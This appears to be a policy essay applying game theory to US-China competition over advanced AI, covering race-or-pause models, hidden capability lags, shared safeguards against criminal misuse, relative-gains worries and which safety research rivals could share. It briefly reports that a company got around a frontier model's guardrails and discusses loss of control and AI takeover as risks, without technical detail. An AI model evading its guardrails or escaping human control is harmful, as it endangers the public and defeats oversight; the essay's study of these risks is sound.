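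In the model, an AI built in a race has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one built by a pausing state has none. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but forecasts of broader catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control, are higher. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to disasters of this size. An earlier survey's estimate for a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. These figures show that many researchers are worried, but they don't measure how much of the danger comes from racing, which the model requires.

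The variables lead to four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is that both states race. In Trust, which is a stag hunt, there are two stable outcomes, in which either both states race or both pause. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the state behind races because it has little chance of winning otherwise.

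For two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Under the paper's formulas, the states are in Preemption if *C* is below about 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if it is higher. The worked example's *C* of 4 would put them in Trust. Safe Harmony is possible because a state that pauses may still win with a safe system, so pausing reduces the danger even if its rival races.

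States can move between worlds without any change in how bad a catastrophe would be, because other changes can also make racing less attractive. If σ doubles to 0.2, racing is less likely to succeed. Racing against a pausing rival then raises the chance of winning to only 68%, and the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If σ stays at 0.1 but *W* falls to 0.7, defeat is easier to accept, and the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

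A large lead can remove the Trust world. If the leader is 0.2 ahead, with σ at 0.1 and *W* at 1, it would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice. The states are then in Subversion for values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6. An agreement between equals may therefore fail if one side pulls ahead, even if neither has changed its view of the danger.

In the model, states can't disagree about the 15%, but changing that figure shows how much trust in one's own AI matters. If two equally capable states each put the risk from racing at 2% and still expected the same gain in speed, they would keep a shared pause only if the cost of catastrophe, *C*, were above about 18, up from 1.6. At *C* = 4 they would be in Preemption instead of Trust.

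Roussel and colleagues believe that states increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures. They also cite that year's Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and the safety institutes that governments later created. These are signs of concern, but a government gives up little by signing a declaration. President Trump's more recent reluctance to add guardrails suggests less concern. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates and that the room for a moratorium looks limited for now.

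Their model also treats each country as a single decision maker that chooses once. They note that a governing party facing an election may have short-term reasons to race that conflict with its country's long-term interests.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Proponents of racing claim that the United States must build superintelligence first because it would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that it would, but argue that this makes racing self-defeating.

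If superintelligence could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival might attack data centres or chip factories before the system was ready. If it could defeat the armed forces of great powers, losing control of it would also threaten the state that built it. And if the builders kept control, a few people would hold more power than democratic checks could contain. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to.

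They also show how a state could decide to build anyway. Suppose the United States is 90% confident that it can control superintelligence, expects a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad. Building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% chance, so it builds. Under these assumptions, a state builds whenever it thinks its own AI is less likely to fail than its rival is to build (*f* < 1 − *p*). If the United States put its chance of losing control at 30%, the same 80% chance of Chinese restraint would be enough for it to hold back.

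Critics of a pause often reason from the prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's announced plan for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. But pausing alone is the worst outcome in a stag hunt too, so this warning doesn't show which game the states are in. The games differ in whether a state would still race if it knew its rival was pausing.

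Some AI executives say they would not race if their competitors paused. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whhe would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and replied, "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Players in a stag hunt would give the same answers. But the answers don't commit either company to anything, and a developer that planned to break the pause might say the same.

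In the worked example, a state would break a shared pause if it estimated *f* at below 10%. Katzke and Futerman's reply doesn't depend on *f*, because a state can trust its AI completely and still fear a war. Suppose that *f* is 2% and that breaking the pause might start a war in which A would lose 4 and be unable to win the race. If the chance of war is above about 8%, A does better to keep the pause. Such a war could begin without an attack on a data centre. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

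The danger of concentrated power is less likely to deter a government from racing. The people who decide whether to race may expect to gain control themselves, and a government that already rules without democratic checks has less reason to fear the loss of those checks.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that states could manage with imperfect verification, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race that each state can accept more doubt about the other. That is right if nothing else changes. But the prospect of a decisive military advantage, which makes mutual restraint so valuable, also makes it worse to pause alone, so each state needs more confidence that the other will pause too.

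### When rivals can change speed

Real developers can speed up or slow down as they watch each other, rather than choosing once between racing and pausing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. The firms seek profit, but the authors think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Each firm advances at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents progress in areas such as alignment research, advances at a constant speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While it is above the threshold, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk can grow the further above the threshold the firm is. Firms that "pace" move along the threshold at speed *g*, so they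 keep improving their AI without risk.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. It determines which of three regions the firms are in:

| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | Both racing and pacing |
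| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing |

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together because the extra profit outweighs the risk, a situation Oye calls deadlock. Between the boundaries, they are in something like a stag hunt, where both would be better off pacing but each will race if it expects the other to race no matter what. Above 1, racing is so dangerous that a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

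Firms in the middle region may keep racing to avoid only a small loss. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader faces a rival that always races. The leader's payoff is 0.3448 if it races too and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up, which is about 1.5% less.

Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing. A more patient firm gives more weight to the later stages of a race, when the risk is highest. But if risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances at nearly the maximum speed.

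Both firms in the model know the true risk. States might disagree about it, and a state that trusted its AI more than the evidence warranted would underestimate it. That state could think the risk was so low that only racing made sense, while its rival thought both could gain by pacing. The rival would then offer an agreement that the confident state saw no reason to accept.

The results above also assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, developers have internal models more capable than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, *L*, before a model is deployed and its capabilities become visible. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. If the lag is six months and safety advances at half the maximum speed, that lead equals three months of racing at full speed.

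The length of the lag matters only at intermediate risk, where firms keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. At low risk they will not keep pacing however short it is, while at high risk they can keep pacing however long it is. The hidden lead brings back the prisoner's dilemma's temptation to cheat, because the cheating firm keeps its advantage even after its rival starts racing too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal models.

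States may find this harder than companies, since they would be showing a military rival how advanced their AI is. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide. But a rival that can see a data centre by satellite still can't tell how capable the models inside are.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress does. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up. Knowing that a rival is close only tells Armstrong's teams how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms are discouraged from cheating because they expect rivals to respond. Openness is therefore more likely to help states that can still change course in time.

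*Racing to Ruin* adds doubts about whether the rival is rational. In this model, a firm that stops developing AI can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. Each firm also thinks the other might be a "crazy" type that never stops. When trust in the rival's rationality is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, rational firms may either stop together or race forever. At high levels, two rational firms become much less likely to race forever. Faster news of a stop has mixed effects, because it rewards a firm for stopping first but also reduces what it loses by waiting for the other to stop.

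Firms may need quite little trust in each other if the danger is great. In one example, a race brings disaster after one period on average, and firms discount the future at 10% per period. If news of a stop takes two periods to arrive on average, stopping together is stable as long as each firm thinks the other is at least about 9% likely to be rational.

A rational government can behave like the crazy type if it is sure its AI cannot fail, because it would see no danger in continuing and might never stop. If A believes B is this confident, A may race even though it understands the danger and would have stopped if B were less sure.

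## Why preventing domestic misuse can suit both sides

Governments that cannot agree to slow AI development may still agree to keep criminals from misusing it. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that even nuclear rivals shared some interests. In their view, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid a war that neither intended, to limit the damage if one came, and to spend less on preparing for it. They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies for these purposes. It could be a treaty, an informal understanding, or restraint by one side that the other side returned.

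On this view, rival states can cooperate on some problems while competing on others. One state's advance in the race for AI capability usually leaves the other worse off, but both usually benefit when either prevents domestic misuse, meaning harmful use of AI by people or groups inside a state who are not acting for it. If China stops a gang from using a Chinese model to attack hospitals, American hospitals are safer too.

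A state that trusts its own AI has more reason to break a shared pause, but no more reason to let criminals use the AI. A system that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to a criminal than an unreliable one.

### Cost, benefit and spill-over

Suppose that a safeguard, such as checking who may use a powerful biology model, costs the state that adopts it *c*. It prevents harm at home, which is worth *b* to that state, and some harm in the rival state, which is worth *s* to the rival. If these values are the same for both states, A and B, then A gets *b* + *s* − *c* when both adopt the safeguard, *b* − *c* when only A does, *s* when only B does, and 0 when neither does.

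Adopting the safeguard changes A's own payoff by *b* − *c*, whatever B does. That leaves three possibilities:

- If *b* is greater than *c*, each state adopts the safeguard for its own sake. This is what Oye calls harmony.
- If *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *s*, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither will adopt the safeguard alone.
- If *c* is greater than *b* + *s*, even joint adoption costs more than it is worth, so no deal pays.

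With *b* = 3 and *s* = 2, A's payoffs at three different costs are:

| | *c* = 2 | *c* = 4 | *c* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Only A adopts | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Only B adopts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither adopts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the safeguard costs 2, A gains 1 by adopting it even if B does nothing. If it costs 4, A loses 1 by adopting it alone. At that cost, A gets 1 if both adopt it, but 2 if only B does.

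Reciprocity can solve this dilemma if the states face it year after year. While both keep their safeguards, each gets 1 a year. If A drops its safeguard, it gets 2 that year, but nothing in later years if B responds by dropping its own for good. Let δ be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. A does better by keeping its safeguard if δ is at least (*c* − *b*)/*s*, which is one half here. If the cost rose to 4.8, δ would have to be at least 0.9, so only a very patient state would keep its safeguard.

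B's threat to drop its safeguard is believable because keeping it alone would cost B 4 and bring it only 3. If the safeguard cost 2, B would hurt itself by dropping it, so the threat would not be believable, but neither state would need a threat.

These payoffs include only each state's own gains and losses. A government that also worries about its rival's gains would value the spill-over less, or even count it as a loss (see "How the race can undermine a narrow agreement").

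### When criminals can switch models

How well a safeguard works in one country often depends on what the other country does, which the formula leaves out. A criminal whom one company turns away can try another company's model. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" in *AI risks from non-state actors*. Criminals can do this internationally because AI models already cross the border in both directions. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that American models are popular with Chinese researchers, who reach them through overseas proxies. He also cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

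The game can change if criminals can switch between the two states' models. Suppose again that the safeguard costs each adopter 2 and is worth 5 to each state if both adopt it. If only one state adopts it, most criminals switch to the other's models, so the adopter's benefit is just 1 and its rival's is 0. After costs, A gets 3 if both adopt the safeguard, −1 if only A does and 0 otherwise. A does best by matching B, which makes this a stag hunt. In the simpler model, each state would have adopted the safeguard at this cost even if the other did not.

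A should now adopt the safeguard if it thinks B is more than 25% likely to do so. If the cost were 4, A would need to be more than 75% sure that B will adopt it. So two governments that both want to stop criminals and don't want to cheat each other could still fail to act because neither knows what the other will do.

### Four kinds of misuse

Nobody has measured *b*, *c* and *s* for real safeguards, so where a given kind of misuse falls is a matter of judgement.

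AI-aided cyberattacks give both governments a strong reason to act at home. Chan gives the example of an attack on a large utility or bank that disrupts a country's energy supply or financial system. These attacks also do a lot of harm abroad, since hackers choose targets across borders. According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. A group could also disguise an attack on one power as the work of the other, so stopping the group might prevent a military crisis.

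But governments also want to hack each other. Chinese officials worry that Anthropic's Mythos model could find software flaws for use against China, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*. So each government would like to keep these abilities from criminals without giving them up itself.

For biological weapons, *s* may be nearly as large as *b*, because an infectious disease that starts in one country can spread to the other. The safeguard can also be fairly narrow. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that developers verify their customers, so that virologists with a legitimate need can use abilities that anonymous users cannot. If most users notice no difference, *c* is small compared with the harm from an engineered epidemic, and each state has good reason to act alone. But a state can hardly tell whether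 its rival has acted. In a reply to Chan, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, notes that laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make other weapons easier to monitor.

Fraud is harder to classify. AI can impersonate a victim's colleagues and write thousands of personal messages, but this takes much the same skill as ordinary business writing. A safeguard strict enough to stop most fraud would block many honest users, so *c* could be high. And if a gang's victims are mostly abroad, its home state would bear the burden of the safeguard while other countries got the benefit. That could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise would lead each state to do more than it would anyway, or *c* could be too high for any deal.

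Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards. A state has two reasons to protect its weights, because a theft could arm criminals and reduce the state's lead. Each power is therefore likely to guard its weights even without an agreement. Mint reports that Chinese officials have considered making the theft or unauthorised disclosure of AI technology a national security offence.

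Whether protecting a model's weights also helps a rival state depends on who would have stolen them. The rival gains when criminals cannot steal the model, but loses if it was hoping to steal the model itself. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose security that would stop well-resourced terrorists and disloyal employees, who happen to be the thieves both powers want to stop. They think that keeping out the most capable states is implausible. Stopping those states could take years and would drive away foreign researchers.

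### What each government already does at home

Both governments restricted powerful models in 2026 without a treaty. On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. He also ordered a classified test of models' hacking ability (Hogue-Spears, *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, 2026). The same order directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026).

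Ten days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models worldwide. The government had acted after Amazon found a way around Fable's guardrails, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic called the method simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses.

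The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners before a broad release on 9 July.

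These measures reflected Washington's concerns about criminals and also, Reuters reports, about misuse by military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Banning foreigners from using a strong model does little to stop an American criminal, but it does keep the model from the rival state, so the June controls were partly a move in the AI race.

Later American measures fit domestic misuse better, but they are voluntary or not yet law. On 29 September six companies promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill introduced in November that would require developers to let the National Security Agency review their strongest models before release. The civilian centre that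 tests models for the government has an annual budget of $10 million. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

Since 2023, China has reviewed AI services before release. Under Article 17 of its rules on generative AI, a company must pass a government security assessment and file its algorithm before launching a service that could sway or mobilise the public. By April 2025, companies had filed 346 services. Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing could extend this review to dangerous capabilities just by writing new standards.

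In July 2026, however, the review, which China had built mainly to control political content, did not seem to cover such capabilities. Trivium China (2026) pointed out that regulators had no standard way to block a model before release or to decide who could use it. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, one contributor wrote that the government did not seem to check new models for cyber or biological abilities, and that Moonshot's powerful Kimi K3 had apparently come out without close scrutiny.

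Beijing has since begun to look at what models can do. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reported that the authorities had started building a test of model safety. By September they were also drafting a mandatory national standard for AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

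On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, citing the risk that non-state actors would use AI to attack critical infrastructure and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft would ban exports of certain attack tools and require licences for the core technology of the largest or best models. One threshold is 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Four Chinese models exceed it, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

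Until the final list takes effect, companies must register such exports in advance, but this does not amount to a ban. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October and could release models openly.

Chinese developers have also become more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models before releasing them, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. Z.ai checked a model's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August.

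The Chinese export rules only partly guard against misuse, because people abroad could still use a restricted model through an app or website, and the rules do not stop criminals inside China. ChinaTalk also finds that many of the proposed controls mainly protect Chinese companies' intellectual property.

If a government adopts a safeguard without asking for anything in return, it probably thinks *b* exceeds *c*. That inference is weaker when the safeguard also hurts a rival or protects an industry, as some of these do, and stronger when it clearly makes the country less competitive. China gains customers and influence abroad by letting people download its models, so limits on the strongest ones suggest that Beijing takes the danger seriously. Trivium China similarly argues that cutting off access to all new models could badly damage China's competitiveness, but letting them spread unchecked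 would expose China itself to cyberattacks.

### How far the common interest reaches

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, expects states to cooperate mainly on preventing AI from dominating humanity. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he said no country wants that to happen, according to RT's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*. He proposed a network of institutions to work out how to build a highly intelligent AI "that doesn't want to get rid of people". But he thought countries were unlikely to cooperate on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or fake videos that manipulate public opinion.

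In the formula, a method for preventing an AI takeover has a very large spill-over, because a takeover that began in one country would threaten every other. Hinton suggests giving AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her baby. If American or Chinese scientists learned how to do that, the discovery might lead to real cooperation, according to GZERO Media (2025). A country could share such a method without losing much, provided the method did not also help its rival build more powerful AI.

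Hinton's list of unlikely subjects for agreement concerns what states do to each other. An agreement on misuse could still cover hacking and fake videos by criminals, because a state can keep its own hackers while wanting to stop everyone else's. However, it may not want to share all its knowledge, since an intelligence agency that tells a rival about a software flaw can no longer use that flaw against the rival.

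Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see more room for agreement. They would let the powers compete in AI, with each threatening to sabotage the other's projects to deter it from seizing total dominance. Threats work less well on terrorists, whose behaviour is harder to predict, so the three writers want states to deny terrorists the means to attack. They propose tracking advanced AI chips, protecting model weights, and building safeguards into the models that the public uses.

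They compare this to securing nuclear material. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons, because neither country would have gained from a theft. In the same way, they argue, the United States could encourage China to guard its AI chips. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skill of an expert virologist.

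Chips are an awkward example of this shared interest, however. *Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates smuggling with a facility in Singapore that buys chips legally and then sends them illegally to China. American chip controls exist largely to slow China down, so Beijing has reason to distrust a tracking system that Washington describes as protection against terrorists. Safeguards on who can use a biology model raise less suspicion, because they don't limit how strong a model the rival can build.

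Chan's essay grew out of an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, and it covers only threats from non-state actors. He suggests that the two countries adopt common safety guidelines for models, share information about people who try to misuse them, and set up a crisis hotline. O'Hanlon supports the proposals but doubts they will be enough while the powers are using advanced technology against each other.

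The Chinese contributors also support limited agreements. Zheng Lefeng stresses that the aim is to restrict non-state actors without constraining either country's AI development. Qi Haotian wants to begin with small steps, such as both countries adopting similar guardrails against chemical and biological misuse.

Zheng also notes that the two-state model leaves out the risk from other countries' AI systems. AI is cheaper and easier to copy than nuclear technology, so criminals could turn to the least regulated system anywhere. The United States and China currently build most of the strongest models, so a deal between them has considerable value. If other countries catch up, the same safeguards would benefit the two powers less unless those countries adopted them too.

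### Whether an easy agreement is worth having

If both governments already restrict their strongest models, an agreement to do so may change nothing. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised this problem in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), arguing that states may keep their treaties because the treaties require little. Other scholars had concluded, from the fact that states keep most of their treaties, that enforcement matters less than many people think. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

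The formula supports them. When *b* exceeds *c*, a promise to adopt the safeguard has no depth, because each state would adopt it anyway. When *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *s*, the promise has depth, but each state is tempted to break it. Keeping an agreement on criminal misuse would therefore be poor evidence that the two powers could keep one on capabilities.

An agreement can still be useful without requiring a large sacrifice. When criminals can switch models, each state's safeguard is worth more if the other state has one too. Neither state needs the threat of punishment to keep such an agreement, but each needs to know what the other is doing. In the example with a cost of 4, a state would not adopt the safeguard if it were 60% sure that its rival would, but it would if it were 80% sure. Even a shallow agreement can supply the information needed to raise its confidence from 60% to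 80%.

Public information about how each government tests AI models is currently patchy. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). China publishes more of its procedure, but outsiders cannot easily tell how thoroughly it checks a model for dangerous skills. Each government could describe its tests to the other without handing over the models. It might leave out the most sensitive details, since an exact account of how a model can help build a weapon is itself dangerous.

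Shared tests would go further. MacCarthy proposes that a neutral body set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and that authorised auditors test every model against them. If both governments accepted the results, neither would have to rely on the other's description of its safeguards. Developers could also use the results to reassure foreign customers. MacCarthy expects each country to ban the other's models if it isn't reassured, which would be costly for the many American companies that use Chinese ones.

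Warnings can help even when neither side changes its safeguards. If an American company catches a group trying to design a pathogen, it could warn Chinese companies to watch for the same pattern of requests. Chan notes that the two governments have already shared limited information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. Such a warning takes little effort and need not reveal how strong the sender's models are.

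Some useful steps don't require an agreement. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) suggest that the United States pay to fix flaws in open-source software on a large scale. American networks use that software, so the repairs could be worth the money even if no other country joined in. Chinese networks use it too, and would become safer at no cost to China. Schelling and Halperin would have recognised this as a first move that China could reciprocate.

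## How the race can undermine a narrow agreement

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

If the United States pays to repair open-source software, Chinese networks become safer too. That might bother a US government that judges its security relative to China's rather than on its own. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states sometimes turn down a deal that would benefit them because the other side would gain more and could later use its new strength against them. He expected this worry to be greater between rivals than between allies, and over security than over trade.

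Relative gains are a state's gains measured against its rival's. A simple model subtracts *k* times the rival's gain from the state's own. When *k* is 0, the state ignores what its rival gets, and when *k* is 1, it counts every gain to the rival as an equal loss to itself.

The earlier safeguard puts a burden of 2 on its adopter and brings benefits of 3 to the adopter and 2 to the rival. If A adopts it alone, A gains a net 1 and B gains 2, so the result is worth 1 − 2*k* to A. If both adopt it, each gains a net 3, so the result is worth 3(1 − *k*) to A.

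| Value to A | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Only A adopts | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Only B adopts | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Neither adopts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At *k* = 0, A adopts the safeguard whatever B does. At *k* = 0.5, A is indifferent. At *k* = 0.75, A does better without the safeguard whatever B does, although both states would still rather both adopt it than neither. The safeguard and the criminals have not changed, but a problem that each state would have handled by itself has become a prisoner's dilemma.

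In the earlier model, a state stops adopting the safeguard alone once *k* passes (*b* − *c*)/*s*, so a larger spill-over makes it more likely to refuse. If the safeguard brought the rival a benefit of 4 instead of 2, A would stop adopting it alone once *k* passed 0.25.

Reciprocity can still sustain the agreement. A does better by keeping its safeguard if δ, the weight it gives to next year's payoff, is at least 0.4 when *k* = 0.75, or at least about 0.73 when *k* = 0.9. The threat to stop cooperating is also more believable than before, because a state that cares this much about its rival's gains would lose by keeping the safeguard when its rival did not.

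The benefits have to be fairly even, though. At *k* = 0.75, A would refuse any deal in which B gained over a third more than A. Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, argued in 1991 that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, because two states that cooperate both gain on everyone else. He thought they mattered most when there were only two states, which is close to the situation of the United States and China as the only two leading AI powers.

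American officials have openly tied the AI talks to the race. In May 2026 Bessent said that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. He did not think they would happen if China had the same lead. According to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, he called keeping that lead "of utmost importance". He may have said this to reassure Americans who disliked the talks, but if he meant it, American support for even a narrow agreement could weaken as China caught up.

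But a government need not use the same *k* for every issue. Preventing an epidemic in China would do nothing for Chinese AI, and few American officials would count it as a loss. But repairing software could close a hole that American intelligence agencies use. Relative gains are therefore a bigger threat to an agreement on hacking than to one on biological weapons. Even a rival's progress in AI can have benefits. Brundage and Werner note that President Trump called the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model a wake-up call for American developers, but also said that Americans would benefit from its efficiency.

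### Safety knowledge a rival could use

An agreement may call for governments to share methods for making AI safer, some of which also make AI more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, uses people's ratings of a model's answers to improve later ones, making the model both better behaved and more useful.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks of cooperation in four areas of safety research. The risks are that cooperation might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal secrets about other strategic technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

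| Area | Main risks | Suited to rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (confirming claims about an AI system or data centre) | Inspectors could learn about chips and security; a partner could hide a way to fake compliance | More |
| Protocols (shared procedures and standards) | States could bend the standards to favour themselves | More |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software for safety research) | The same tools could speed up other AI research; a partner could tamper with them | Less |
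| Evaluations (tests of what models can do) | Tests could reveal how to get more from a model, or expose military and cyber secrets | Less |

Protocols carry little risk mainly because they record what both sides already know. For verification, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws. They do not rule out cooperation in the other two areas. They compared risks but did not measure benefits, so cooperation in an area that suits rivals may still achieve little.

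An agreement on misuse depends on tests for biological and hacking skills, but sharing those tests could help a rival improve its own models. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and their methods can improve it. For example, telling a model to think step by step helped it on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their systems. A good test of a dangerous skill also lets anyone trying to build that skill measure their progress. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could more easily share tests for false or biased content, but those would do little to stop terrorists from misusing AI.

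Some of the safer work would still help. The two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident and what to report about it. They could write common standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own security measures secret. They could also compare ways of testing the systems that monitor AI, which would reveal less than comparing tests of the AI itself.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel", which is less demanding than a binding agreement. Each country would reduce the dangers of its own AI to protect its own people, whatever the other did. The two would meet to share warnings and testing methods. He thinks Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

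The idea behind those figures is sensible, but they would be hard to apply because nobody has a common scale for safety and capability. If American companies already used the technique, only Chinese models would gain the 2%, so a government worried about its lead might still refuse to share the technique.

Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other's promises, but he thinks officials can tell from a serious discussion whether their counterparts understand a risk and have worked on it. Without that information, each side is likely to assume the other is ignoring safety. Talks could therefore help two states that would each adopt a safeguard if they expected the other to. They would help less in the *k* = 0.75 column, where neither state wants to act first and each would prefer to let the other act alone. Sheehan also opposes trading Chinese safety measures for American chips, because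 he thinks a country that adopts such measures only as a concession will carry them out badly.

American senators disagree about whether the US should talk to China about AI at all. In Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?*, the Republican James Lankford supports a dialogue, while the Democrat Richard Blumenthal expects it to lead to theft of intellectual property. Yet Bucknall and colleagues point out that American and Chinese researchers already work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and that some of this work is on AI safety. Officials could start by discussing what those researchers have already published, which would reveal nothing new.

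### When safer AI is more tempting to use

Better safety can also make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be first to use a new technology successfully. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster for both states, such as an accidental war or terrorists stealing a weapon. States learn over time, and one that learns enough can use the technology safely.

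A disaster costs each state 1. Losing the race costs the loser *e*, which again stands for enmity and is less than 1.

Making the powerful version safer reduces the danger each time a state uses it, but may also persuade states to use it when they would otherwise have held back. Overall risk rises if the improvement is large enough to persuade them but too small to offset the extra danger they then accept. Stafford and colleagues prove that this can happen when the weaker version is moderately effective and carries little risk.

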